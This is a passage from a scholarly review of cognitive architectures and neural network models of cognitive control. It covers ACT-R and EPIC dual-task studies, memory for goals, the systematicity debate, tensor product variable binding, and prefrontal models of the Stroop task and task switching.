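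Byrne and Anderson (2001), in *Serial Modules in Parallel*, reproduced this result, which had seemed to favor EPIC, in a version of ACT-R that fires one rule at a time. In their model, one rule chooses the spoken answer. While the speech module prepares the word, a second rule can look up the right finger, and a third releases the key press once the speech has begun. They set two parameters from the times at the longest gap. The model then predicted the times at the shorter gaps, and it accounted for 91 percent of the variation. They took the idea of holding back a response from EPIC. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people hold responses back, but it doesn't show that they make two choices at once.

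Schumacher's group also found people who could do two such tasks together with almost no slowdown. When a tone and a visual signal arrived simultaneously, the spoken response took 456 milliseconds, compared with 445 alone, and the key press took 283, compared with 279. ACT-R can match this as well, because detecting a position takes less time than identifying a tone, so the two rules fire at different moments.

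Unlike EPIC, the serial theory has to predict that when two well-practised choices fall at exactly the same moment, one waits for up to 50 milliseconds. Hazeltine and colleagues trained people extensively and found that a little interference remained. They estimated that it was 20 to 40 milliseconds at worst, though 50 was still within range. They took such a small delay as evidence against a central bottleneck, but Anderson and colleagues point out that it is about the size their serial theory allows.

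Harder tasks give clearer results. Byrne and Anderson had 30 students listen to two digits and say their product, while also pressing a key to judge a written sum such as 6 + 3 = 10. The tasks used different senses and responses, and the students could answer in either order. Even so, when they gave the product first, the judgement slowed by almost a millisecond for every millisecond cut from the gap between the two problems. In another experiment, 34 students saw three digits, judged whether the first two added up to the third, and said the sum or product of the outer two. The later response came 57 milliseconds after they could have finished by doing the tasks one after the other.

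These students were not thinking in parallel to any useful extent. Byrne and Anderson accept that the results don't refute EPIC, because EPIC allows parallel thought without requiring it, and a modeller can always add rules that delay a task. That makes EPIC hard to test on this point. The results also don't show which process makes one task wait for the other. Both tasks need arithmetic facts, so a memory that retrieves one fact at a time would delay them even if any number of rules could fire at once.

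### Sharing time without a scheduler

Johnson pointed out that ACT-R had difficulty modelling interleaved tasks, since every rule had to match the one current goal. *Threaded Cognition* (Salvucci and Taatgen, 2008) extended ACT-R so that several goals could be active together, each with its own thread of processing. A thread takes a module as soon as it is free and releases it when finished with it. Only one rule can fire at a time, so if two threads are ready, the one that has gone longer without firing goes first. No component plans the schedule. Salvucci and Taatgen compare this to a cook with several orders, who can bake fish while pasta boils and loses time only when two dishes need the oven, or the cook, at once.

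Salvucci and Taatgen objected to EPIC's executive because it has to be different for each pair of tasks, whereas someone who can wash dishes and do mental arithmetic can do both together the first time they try. EPIC's developers had tried to write a general executive for an experiment in which people kept a moving cursor on a target while responding to arrows. They tried two versions, but neither matched people's behaviour, so they went back to an executive written for that experiment. Threaded cognition combined a simple tracking model with a simple arrow model, and accounted for 97 percent of the variation in tracking error and 74 percent of the variation in response time to the arrows.

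Threaded cognition also explains why practice helps. A beginner must retrieve each instruction from memory before acting on it, so two new tasks compete for memory at nearly every step. ACT-R gradually merges each instruction with the rules that interpret it, so the instruction no longer has to be retrieved. Schumacher's participants showed interference in their first dual-task sessions and none by the fifth day, and the model reproduced this.

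Schumacher then told the same participants to give the tone priority, and the delay returned. This is strong evidence for EPIC's claim that much of the refractory period comes from instructions. The threaded model also reproduces the delay, but only because its builders now start the visual thread after the spoken response has begun. Salvucci and Taatgen call this a slight modification, but turning "do the tone first" into a schedule is the sort of job that people had assigned to the executive. Their theory shows that two tasks can share time without a scheduler, but it doesn't explain how people set priorities. It leaves room for supervisory threads in more complicated cases.

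### Goals that fade

Planning raises a different problem, because a planner has to set a goal aside and return to it. Soar, and ACT-R until the early 2000s, kept goals in a stack, where removing the newest goal exposes the one below it, perfectly preserved. Altmann and Trafton (2002) argued in *Memory for goals* that the stack had begun as a convenience for programmers and that psychologists had come to treat it as a fact about the mind. Their model did without ACT-R's stack and treated goals as ordinary memories that fade.

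In their model, the most active goal in memory directs behaviour. A goal's activation is ln(*n*/√*T*), where *n* is how many times the person has brought it to mind and *T* is the time in seconds since it was formed. Ten rehearsals in the first second give an activation of 2.3. Eight seconds later, without more rehearsal, it falls to 1.2. A new goal therefore needs a burst of rehearsal to rise above older ones, but too much would make it hard to displace later. An older goal regains control only when something reminds the person of it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the disks can act as reminders. Someone who plans to move disk 3 to the middle peg is thinking about disk 3 at the time, so uncovering it a few moves later brings the plan back.

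Altmann and Trafton tested the model on times from an earlier experiment. To move a four-disk tower, a person works backwards from the largest disk and sets a goal for each disk in the way. People took 9.7 seconds on the first move, 6.6 on the ninth, 5.4 on the thirteenth, and between 2 and 3.1 on the others. The model forms and rehearses a new plan on each of the three slow moves, and each plan has one disk fewer than the last. The model accounted for 99 percent of the variation in times with four disks and 95 percent with five. With goal retrieval disabled, the five-disk figure fell to 52 percent.

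A model with a perfect goal stack fits the times equally well, so the times alone can't show that goals fade. Errors are more informative, because the stack model never makes a wrong move. Altmann and Trafton froze their model after fitting the times and used it to predict how many moves people would need on average:

| | Four disks | Five disks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible | 15 | 31 |
| Model's prediction | 17.7 | 50.6 |
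| People | 19.2 | 53.5 |

This is better evidence than the fit to the times. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found further support by interrupting people in the middle of Tower of London problems. The longer the interruption, the longer people took to retrieve the goal, as expected if goals fade. More complex interruptions also slowed them, so time isn't the only factor. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) applies the idea to how people remember to do something later.

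### Where do control strategies come from?

Modellers still have to write the strategies that these models follow. Taatgen (2013) complained that they either write new control strategies for each task, with few constraints, or build them into the architecture, which is implausible because people learn strategies and differ in which ones they use. His PRIMs theory breaks rules down into primitive operations, such as copying an item from one place in working memory to another or checking whether two items match. Practice combines these into larger rules, some of which carry over to other tasks.

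Actransfer, the version of PRIMs built on ACT-R, reproduced how people transfer skills between text editors and between sets of mental calculations. But in *Toward Unifying Cognitive Architecture and Neural Task Set Theories* (2020), Stearns and Laird pointed out that *F*, the factor that converts activation into time, was 1.5 in the editing model and 0.15 in the arithmetic model. Retrieving an instruction initially took about 0.95 seconds in the editing model and 0.07 seconds in the arithmetic model. A tenfold difference in *F* is unjustified if people retrieve instructions the same way in every task, so Stearns and Laird concluded that the theory left out some mental work.

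They proposed that the missing work was changing task sets. Their model PROP3, a revision of Stearns's PROPS, groups the rules for each part of a task into a bundle called a procedure context. In every task, opening a subgoal takes 50 milliseconds and fetching a bundle takes 100. Text editing needs many switches because it has many nested steps, while the arithmetic needs few. With these fixed times, PROP3 came close to the time scale of both tasks without a separate factor for each.

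The same mechanism gave a partial account of the Stroop task. Chein and Morrison found that 20 days of memory training reduced people's interference from clashing colour words. PROP3 can read the word at once but must fetch a further bundle to name the ink. With training, it learns to fetch that bundle during the pause before each word, which reduces the interference, though the match to people isn't exact. PROP3 also carried over more arithmetic skill than people did, which may mean that people don't store calculations in such separable parts.

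### How much does a good fit prove?

A free parameter is a number the modeller can adjust to improve the match with the data. With enough of them, a model can match almost any data, so the match means little. In *Constraints in Cognitive Architectures*, Taatgen and Anderson say that a good model should have few free parameters, predict results as well as describe them, and learn its own knowledge of the task.

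Except for Actransfer, the models in this section use fairly few parameters. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that *F* and the threshold *τ* have varied substantially from model to model, but they found that the two tend to move together, so a modeller can't choose both freely. Several models also predict data they weren't fitted to, including the Tower of Hanoi errors and the responses at short gaps. These successes show that simple mechanisms can produce human timing without a component that understands the task, but not that people use those mechanisms. EPIC and ACT-R, for example, match much of the same dual-task data with opposite assumptions about whether thought is serial.

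Hand-written rules are a bigger weakness, because counting parameters doesn't capture them. The Tower of Hanoi model includes a shortcut that it uses half the time, and the experiment had guided its participants towards the strategy that the modellers programmed. Even the models that learn are given some help at the start. Threaded cognition's beginner receives its instructions in simplified language, because the model can't fully parse ordinary sentences. Taatgen and colleagues (2015) concede that PRIMs still needs task-specific operators, and the theory doesn't explain how people form them. This may be why both Actransfer and PROP3 were too fast on the first two days of text editing, when people were still working out what to do. An earlier model by Stearns and Laird accounted for the missing time by learning the structure of the task as it went along.

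## Why were early neural networks thought unable to do this?

Soar and ACT-R get much of their flexibility from rules with variables. The neural networks of the 1980s consisted of units, weights and activity, with no rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published two volumes on parallel distributed processing, the idea that each act of thought depends on many simple units working together. Connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with such networks, grew quickly. Its models did well at recognising letters, reading words aloud and forming past tenses, but they contributed much less to explaining how people solve the kinds of puzzle that Newell and Simon had studied.

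Critics thought there were principled reasons for this gap. They claimed that nothing in a network ensures that a mind able to think one thought can also think closely related ones, and that networks can't attach values to variables, adopt a new rule without slow retraining, or control sequences of steps. People often treated these claims as one, but some have held up much better than others.

### Does one thought bring others with it?

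The best-known argument comes from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. It makes sense if sentences have parts, since someone who knows the pattern and the words can put either noun in either place. If people learned English from a huge phrase book, they could memorise one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic too, because anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They were prepared to bet that the same is true of most animals. It would be strange if one could teach an animal to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one where the triangle is larger.

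In a network, one unit might stand for the whole thought that John loves the girl, and another for the thought that the girl loves John. Nothing about the first unit requires the second to exist. Finer units such as "John as lover" and "the girl as loved" don't help much, because "John as lover" is no more closely related to "John as loved" than to any other unit. Links between units don't help either, because a link means that one unit sends activity to another, not that one thing is part of another, as in a grammatical tree.

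The same difficulty affects reasoning. A symbolic program can infer "Mary went to the store" from "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" because the conclusion is part of the premise, and one rule can extract it from every sentence of that form. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, the unit for the whole premise comes to excite the unit for the conclusion because the two have been active together in training, so each new pair of sentences needs its own training.

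Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that one could train a network to represent both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John." They objected that connectionism equally allowed a mind that could have one thought and not the other, so it left systematicity unexplained. The objection is fair, but symbolic architectures don't fully explain systematicity either, because they make it easy without guaranteeing it. A Soar agent could have a rule that responds to "John loves the girl" as a single pattern and no rule for the reverse. To be systematic, it needs a rule with variables for the lover and the loved, which someone must write or the agent must learn.

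*How Limited Systematicity Emerges* (O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, 2014) concludes that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, but more systematic than the networks of the 1980s. It points out that readers give "flies" and "like" different meanings in "time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana", which they could not do if they handled every word without regard to its neighbours. People easily work out whose age to check in a bar that serves only over-21s, but do much worse on the same logical problem in abstract terms. But people can also tell that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical although it means nothing, and they can learn algebra and logic.

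Experiments support the second half of that conclusion. *Systematicity* presents psychological data in which people generalised from structure alone, and simulates two widely used kinds of network, one that only passes activity forward and one that also feeds some of it back. Neither generalised as far as the people did. A third kind of network, built to represent relations, overcame this limitation. The argument therefore worked well against the standard networks of its time but does not show that every network must fail.

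### Putting values into roles

The successful networks in that study used a solution to the binding problem, the problem of attaching a value such as "dog" to a role such as "the one that chases". Suppose a network represents "dog" by the activity of two units, (1, 2), and "cat" by (3, 1). If it represents "dog chases cat" by adding the two patterns, the result is (4, 3). "Cat chases dog" gives the same result, so the sum doesn't show who is chasing whom.

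Paul Smolensky's solution was to give roles patterns too. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, introduced the tensor product representation, and *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) developed it. Each unit in the combined pattern computes one feature of the value times one feature of the role, and the network adds up the results for all the pairs. Let the chaser role be (0.6, 0.8) and the chased role (0.8, −0.6). "Dog chases cat" then needs four units:

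| Unit | Dog as chaser | Cat as chased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| value feature 1 × role feature 1 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 3.0 |
| value feature 1 × role feature 2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 3 × −0.6 = −1.8 | −1.0 |
| value feature 2 × role feature 1 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 2.0 |
| value feature 2 × role feature 2 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × −0.6 = −0.6 | 1.0 |

The network finds the chaser by multiplying the totals by the chaser pattern. The first feature of the answer is 3.0 × 0.6 + (−1.0) × 0.8 = 1, and the second is 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2, which gives (1, 2), the dog. Using the chased pattern instead gives (3, 1), the cat. "Cat chases dog" produces different totals, 2.6, 1.8, 2.2 and −0.4, so the two thoughts no longer look the same. An animal new to the network can also go into either role without any training, because the multiplication works for any pattern.

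The network recovers the values exactly because the two role patterns are at right angles and have a length of one. Reading with the chaser pattern multiplies the cat's pattern by 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0 and the dog's by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Penn's lecture *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* gives a weaker condition, that the roles need only be linearly independent (no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others), provided that the network learns a suitable pattern for reading out each one. If the chased role were (0.6, 0.8) and the chaser role (1, 0), reading with (1, 0) would return the dog mixed with some of the cat, but reading with (1, −0.75) would return the dog alone.

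With only two role features, a third role can't be independent of the other two, and the retrieved values begin to blur together. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation, and it seems more like human memory than a full register does. The method also needs many units. Binding a value with 100 features to a role with 10 takes 1,000 units, and each further level of nesting, as in "the girl saw that the dog chased the cat", multiplies that number by ten.

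Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of such a representation aren't actually present in it. In a written sentence the word "dog" is on the page, but in the table above no unit holds the dog, and the 3.0 comes partly from the cat. They argued that parts which aren't present can't cause anything. This objection seems weak as a claim about what networks can do, because a network can use the dog's pattern after multiplying by a role. It is stronger as a claim about explanation, because somebody chose the roles and arranged for the network to multiply by them, and connectionism doesn't explain why a network must come to do so.

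Networks can also bind variables without multiplying patterns. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* (van der Velde and de Kamps, 2015) compares binding to air travel. Two airfields can be linked by giving them the same label, but a passenger also links them by flying from one to the other. In the paper's model, a temporary path opens between two patterns and activity flows along it. This lets the network connect words into sentences it has not processed before. The claim that neural networks can't bind variables is therefore false in general, although it was true of most of the networks connectionists were using.

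### New rules and long sequences

A network that stores a task entirely in its weights has to change them to do something else, and the change can damage what it learned before. For example, a unit might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. Its weights start at 0 and 0. Training it to output 1 when both inputs are on moves them to 0.5 and 0.5. Training it next to output 0 when only the first input is on lowers the first weight to 0. When both inputs are on again, the unit now outputs 0.5 instead of 1. Weights of 0 and 1 would give the right output in both cases, and the unit would reach them if training alternated between the two. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic interference.

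Gradual changes to a network's weights are a bad description of how someone who hears "now sort by shape" does so on the next card. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a symbolic machine can hold an explicit rule and apply it, whereas a connectionist one lacks both the structure to encode the rule and the executive mechanism to apply it. They did not claim that all regular behaviour comes from stored rules, and they noted that symbolic theorists had disagreed for decades about which rules are explicit. Following a spoken instruction is one of the clearest cases of explicit rule use, so their challenge matters more for deliberate thought than for forming past tenses. But it applies only to networks whose rules are in their weights. A network that could hold the current rule in its activity could change its behaviour as soon as it was instructed, without any change to its weights.

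Long sequences raise a related problem about memory. A person who can't multiply two large numbers in her head can do so with pencil and paper, which suggests that she knew the procedure and only lacked somewhere to keep the intermediate results. Memory can likewise be added to a conventional computer without changing its program. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this isn't possible in a network, because adding units also adds connections and so produces a different machine.

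Rumelhart and McClelland replied that a model of the mind should reproduce human limits. Few people can follow "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", so they argued that a theory of the mind doesn't need a mechanism that handles nested structures perfectly. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, which also has structures inside structures. Both observations are correct, and they suggest that people have a general procedure limited by a small working memory. Jeffrey Elman's recurrent network later learned to predict plausible continuations of phrases such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", using units whose activity reflected the earlier words. This was progress, but predicting the next word is very different from choosing a series of actions to reach a goal.

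### The Newell Test

By 2003 there was enough work on both sides for a broader comparison. Anderson and his ACT-R collaborator Christian Lebiere took 12 requirements that Newell had set for any theory of the human mind and applied them to ACT-R and to what they called classical connectionism. They named the exercise the Newell Test. Their grades were:

| Requirement | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
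|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Coping with a changing world | Mixed | Better |
| Combining knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
| Development in childhood | Better | Worse |
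| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Realisation in the brain | Best | Worse |

The grades in this table rank the requirements within each theory and don't compare the two theories. Anderson and Lebiere thought it improper to judge their own theory against a rival, so they gave each theory one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". Connectionism's "worse" on real-time performance means that it did worse there than on most other requirements, and ACT-R's "worse" on the brain means the same. A theory that was excellent at everything would still have received four "worse" grades.

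Their reasons do compare the theories, and are more useful. On flexibility, they accepted that a universal computer can be built from network units, but thought this was not in the spirit of connectionism, whose models usually did one task each. They doubted that such models could manage complex sequences with goals inside goals, and noted that there were few demonstrations. On timing, they complained that modellers converted a network's activity into reaction times in inconsistent and often arbitrary ways, whereas every step in ACT-R has a duration. On combining knowledge, they pointed to infants who seem to learn patterns of repeated syllables and recognise them in new syllables. Standard networks struggled with this, which is a small case of a rule with a variable. Connectionism had the better record on language and child development, where it had produced detailed models, and it made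 clear claims about how the brain carries out thought.

Several commentators objected to the kind of network Anderson and Lebiere had chosen to grade. The two had defined classical connectionism as networks of simple units that learn by rules such as backpropagation. Francisco Calvo Garzón called this a straw man, and described a network with two-way connections, competition between units and an additional learning rule. After earlier training on syllables that were sometimes repeated, it learned to tell the infants' patterns apart. Stephen Grossberg called the graded version "Carnegie Mellon connectionism", after the university where both Anderson and McClelland worked. Anderson and Lebiere still thought they had graded the core of the field, but conceded that other kinds of network don't necessarily have trouble with symbols, and described ACT-R as a higher-level account of such a network.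 This greatly weakened the claim that networks in general can't support symbolic thought.

McClelland, whose own approach was under examination, objected instead to placing the principles of processing and learning at the symbolic level. In *Developing a domain-general framework for cognition*, McClelland, Plaut and colleagues (2003) accepted that thought has a symbolic level, but saw a rule as an approximation to what many units do together, and found the cases where it fails informative. Their main example was the English past tense. Of the verbs with irregular past tenses, 59 percent still have a past tense that ends in a *d* or *t* sound, as "kept" does. In a network, the connections that turn "like" into "liked" also help to turn "keep" into "kept". An ACT-R model of the time produced each past tense either from the general rule or from a separate memory or rule for that verb, so an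 irregular verb gained nothing from being partly regular. McClelland and colleagues suggested letting several rules contribute to one answer, and observed that symbolic models had been improving by becoming more like networks.

This is good evidence about word forms, which people produce hundreds of times a day without thinking. It doesn't settle how people plan or follow a new instruction, which they may do by using one rule at a time. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that connectionist models still had many limitations, but said this was because researchers hadn't yet had the chance to address everything. In 2003, there were few results to support the expectation that further work would extend these models to deliberate thought.

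### Networks built to run rules

Some researchers took a more direct route and built rule systems out of network parts, which is hard to do. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) explains that ACT-R has to check the conditions of tens of thousands of rules about every 50 milliseconds. Each check tests whether the contents of several buffers are equal, and the winning rule then has to send information from one buffer to another. Networks of simple units are good at recognising familiar patterns, but they are less suited to detecting whether two arbitrary patterns are the same.

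David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton's distributed connectionist production system (1988) was an early success. Its working memory stored each fact as three symbols from an alphabet of 25. The network could represent all 15,625 possible facts with 2,000 units because each unit responded to 216 of them. A typical fact switched on about 28 units, and it counted as present when most of those were active. Each rule required two facts, which could share a variable. Two further groups of units each settled on one stored fact, while other units steered them towards pairs that fitted a rule and agreed on the variable's value. The winning rule then added or removed facts, and the process started again.

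The system did carry out a sequence of rules with a variable, representing symbols only as patterns of activity. But it could keep only a handful of facts distinct at once, its rules had a rigid form, and it ran them one at a time, as ACT-R does. Its builders also worked out the connections themselves, so it showed that a network can run rules, but not that one would learn to.

Neuro-Soar, which Bonghan Cho, Paul Rosenbloom and Charles Dolan presented in 1991, did something similar for Soar. It used network units to match rules to working memory and to choose what to do next in pursuit of a goal. The network was a possible way to build Soar's design, and it left the theory of thinking largely unchanged.

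Lebiere and Anderson's network version of ACT-R (1993) had a larger effect on the theory it implemented. Each rule became a unit whose connections matched a particular goal, and the units competed until one won. The winner then opened a path between the goal and a memory. To add 2 and 3, it let the two numbers flow to a memory for addition facts and the answer flow back. The rule needed no explicit variable because the path carried whatever numbers it received. O'Reilly and colleagues report that this design forced a considerable simplification of ACT-R. Facts could no longer contain lists, and rules could no longer search for arbitrarily complicated patterns. The network also favoured separate modules that each work in parallel internally and exchange information one step at a time, an arrangement that brain imaging later supported. *Dynamically Partitionable Autoassociative Networks as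 a Solution to the Neural Binding Problem* (2012) describes a newer network that implements the part of ACT-R that matches and moves symbols, but only sketches how the network might acquire new rules.

In their 2010 work on connecting symbolic and neural models, Patrick Simen and Thad Polk argued that part of a network behaves like a rule or like a pattern recogniser depending on how strongly its units feed their output back to themselves. A unit with the usual S-shaped function, a feedback weight of 2 and a bias of −1 has a single resting level of 0.5. It drifts back there after any disturbance, so its activity reflects the input it is getting. If the weight is 8 and the bias −4, the unit has two stable levels, about 0.02 and 0.98. A brief, strong input moves it from the low level to the high one, and it stays there after the input ends. Simen and Polk built limited rule systems from such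 units and used them to explain how brain damage affects problem solving, which Soar has no obvious way to do. However, the modeller had to choose the feedback strengths and the wiring.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated this kind of work. They had no objection to networks as an account of how the brain implements a symbolic mind, but thought such an account might constrain psychology no more than quantum mechanics does. *Systematicity redux* presents the resulting dilemma for connectionism, which is inadequate if it can't explain systematic thought and offers no alternative to a symbol system if it explains such thought by implementing one. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks, including Smolensky's, that people had proposed as ways out of the dilemma, and finds it generally unclear whether they succeed.

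Under the dilemma, the neural-network versions of Soar and ACT-R mostly count as implementations of symbolic systems, because people put the rules there and one still explains the networks' behaviour by describing those rules. They do show that networks can perform such tasks. Trying to build ACT-R from network parts also changed its account of the mind, which casts doubt on the idea that implementation is irrelevant. The dilemma would be much weaker if a network acquired these abilities through training, without anyone designing the rules or roles in advance, but early connectionists had no such network to show.

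## Can a neural network hold a task rule and switch to another?

A network could follow a new rule without retraining if a few units held the rule in their activity and altered how the rest of the network responds. Modellers have worked on this idea since about 1990. At first they put the rules into their networks by hand, and only later got networks to learn them.

### One unit for each task

*On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) describes an influential early model of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink of a colour word and try to ignore the word. The network has two pathways, one for ink colours and one for words. Each runs from two input units, for red and green, through two intermediate units to a pair of response units that both pathways share. The network trained on words about ten times as often as on colours, to reflect how much more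 practice people have at reading, so the word pathway developed stronger connections. During training the network never saw a word and an ink colour together.

Two more units represent the tasks "name the colour" and "read the word". Each sends equal activity to both intermediate units in its own pathway, so it changes the pathway's sensitivity without favouring either colour or either word. Every intermediate unit has a bias of −4, and its task unit, when active, adds 4 and brings the total to 0. A unit's output is 1/(1 + e^(−total)). This curve is steepest at 0, where a small change in input has about fourteen times the effect it has at −4.

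Suppose the ink is red. It adds 2.20 to one of the colour units. If the colour task is off, that unit's total is −1.80 and its output is 0.14. If the task is on, the total is 2.20 and the output is 0.90. The equivalent figures for a word unit are slightly higher, because its input connection has a strength of 2.63:

| Intermediate unit | Output at rest, task off | Output with stimulus, task off | Output at rest, task on | Output with stimulus, task on |
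|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Word | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

When the network names colours, the ink moves its unit by 0.40, but the ignored word still moves its own unit by 0.18. The word's signal then travels along stronger connections to the response units, so a clashing word slows the answer. When the network reads, the ignored ink moves its unit by only 0.12, and its signal travels along weaker connections. The ink therefore interferes less with reading than the word does with colour naming, as Stroop found.

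The same curve explains why a matching word helps people less than a clashing word hurts them. Suppose the correct response unit has a total input of 1 and an output of 0.73. A matching word that adds 1 raises the output to 0.88, a gain of 0.15. A clashing word that subtracts 1 lowers it to 0.50, a loss of 0.23. Several earlier researchers had proposed separate mechanisms for the two effects, whereas Cohen and colleagues got both from a curve they had chosen for other reasons.

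They also tested the network on an experiment by Colin MacLeod and Dunbar, in which people learned to call unfamiliar shapes by colour names. After one day of practice, a shape's ink colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape did not interfere with naming the ink. After 20 days and 2,520 trials per shape, the shapes interfered strongly with naming the ink. When the network was given a new pathway for shapes and trained for the same number of trials, its interference reversed too, which supports the view that automatic and deliberate processes differ by degree. The network matched people's results less well when one stimulus appeared well before the other. When the ink came first, it interfered slightly with the network's reading, but it did not interfere with people's reading in the original experiment.

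On the first day the network was also far slower than people at naming shapes. The modellers fixed this by adding a second, indirect pathway whose connections could do the new task from the start, as a stand-in for whatever people use when a task is new. But the ability to do a new task from the start is what defenders of symbolic models had asked about. The modellers also set the task units' connections by hand, and assumed that some other part of the mind had understood the instructions and switched on the right unit. The model therefore explains how a rule changes behaviour once it is in place, but not how it gets there.

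### The prefrontal cortex as a source of bias

Milner's card-sorting patients had lost part of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, proposed that this region does for the whole brain what the task units do for the Stroop network. In their theory, its neurons stay active to represent a goal and the means of reaching it, and this activity favours some pathways elsewhere in the brain over others.

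Miller and Cohen give the example of a visitor to England who is about to cross a street and looks left out of habit. While she keeps in mind that she is in England, activity in her prefrontal cortex favours the pathway that makes her look right, but if that activity lapses, she looks left again. Each time she looks right, that pathway's connections strengthen, until she no longer needs to think about it. Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator, who sets the route but doesn't carry the trains. The theory therefore predicts that frontal damage should leave the parts of a skill intact but disturb their coordination, as in a patient who stirred his coffee and then added the cream. It also predicts that brain scans should often show activity in the pathways without activity in the prefrontal cortex, but rarely show prefrontal activity without activity in the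 pathways.

The theory distinguishes control through activity from control through weights. Building new pathways by changing weights is slow and may disrupt old ones, while switching between existing pathways by changing activity is quick. This answers the complaint that a network must retrain to follow a different rule, as long as the pathways already exist. Miller and Cohen acknowledge that people can be asked to do almost anything, such as "wink whenever I say bumblydoodle", and that the prefrontal cortex is unlikely to have an activity pattern ready for every request. They suggest that it forms new patterns when needed, but say the mechanisms for this are largely unknown.

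The theory also needs a way to determine when a pathway requires more help. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) proposed that the brain measures conflict, the extent to which incompatible responses are active together. For two responses that inhibit each other, conflict is proportional to the product of their activations. The product is 0.09 if "red" is at 0.9 and "green" at 0.1, but 0.30 if they are at 0.6 and 0.5. According to the theory, this measurement happens in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that responds when conflict occurs. In the model, high conflict on one trial strengthens the task unit on the next, which explains why people cope better with a clashing stimulus if the previous one also clashed.

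A conflict signal is a number that can be computed without any understanding, so this part of the theory needs no homunculus. But the signal indicates only that the current task needs more support, not which task to do. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed a larger role for the anterior cingulate, which weighs the expected benefit of extra control against the effort it would require.

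### What the last task leaves behind

Alan Allport and colleagues argued that the switch cost comes from interference by the previous task rather than from the time needed to reconfigure the task set. Gilbert and Shallice (2002), in *Task Switching: A PDP Model*, tested this idea by changing the Stroop network so that its task units keep a fraction of their activity from one trial to the next. When the task changes, the wrong task unit therefore starts out active and the right one suppressed. Each stimulus also forms a temporary link to the task the network has just used it for, and so tends to reactivate that task on the next trial.

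An external input also indicates which task is due. This input is stronger for colour naming because the colour pathway is weaker. When the network switched from naming colours to reading words, its colour unit was therefore still strongly active, and the word unit received only a weak signal to displace it. The carry-over account thus predicts, oddly, that switching to word reading, the easier task, should slow responses more than switching to colour naming. In a simulation with runs of four trials and the same stimulus throughout, the network took 273 milliseconds longer on the first word-reading trial after a switch than on the second. For colour naming, the difference was 123 milliseconds.

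Allport's group had found the same pattern in people. It is hard to explain if the delay measures the time needed to set up the new task, because a familiar task ought to be quicker to set up. Their experiments also supported the idea that a stimulus can remind people of a task they have done with it before. People were slower to switch to word reading if they had recently named the colour of the same item.

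Supporters of the reconfiguration account had argued that interference from the previous task should fade gradually, whereas in some experiments the delay disappears after a single trial. In the network, almost all of the delay also disappeared after one trial, because its task units settle into the right state while it produces its first answer, leaving little interference for the next trial. This removes a strong argument against carry-over, and the network behaved similarly when the modellers chose its settings at random within a range. But Monsell and colleagues found pairs of tasks in which switching to the harder one causes a longer delay, so an account of switching must explain both this pattern and the reverse. And even if the delay comes from carry-over and doesn't measure control, control is still necessary, because the network would never change tasks without outside input, which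 the modellers supply.

Herd, O'Reilly and colleagues (2014), in *A neural network model of individual differences in task switching abilities*, argue that both explanations are probably right and hard to separate, since replacing one task set with another takes time partly because the old one tends to persist. Their network also predicts that making prefrontal activity clearer and less noisy reduces interference on the Stroop task but makes switching harder. Studies of twins have found a similar trade-off. After accounting for the ability that all tests of control share, the skill specific to switching correlates negatively with IQ (−0.24) and positively with some behavioural problems. The model reproduces the direction of such patterns but not their size.

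Models other than neural networks can also explain these delays. Altmann, who had modelled goals as fading memories, presented a rival account with Wayne Gray in *An integrated model of cognitive control in task switching* (2008). They propose that people look up the latest task in memory, where records of earlier tasks interfere. Their model also reproduces a gradual slowing within a run of the same task, which they say other theories don't address.

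### When to update and when to protect

In all these models, a rule held in the network's activity has to survive distractions but be replaced as soon as the rule changes. Strong connections among the units that hold the rule protect it, but they also make it harder to replace. A network can avoid this compromise with gating, a learned signal that controls when to update working memory and when to protect it.

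O'Reilly and his colleagues illustrate the problem with a task called 1-2-AX. The participant sees a series of digits and letters and has to respond to certain pairs. If the latest digit was a 1, the target is an X straight after an A. If it was a 2, the target is a Y straight after a B. The digit has to stay in memory while the letters come and go, which a single store with a single gate can't manage. Two stores with separate gates can:

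| Symbol | In memory when it arrives | Target? | Gate that then opens |
|---|---|---|---|
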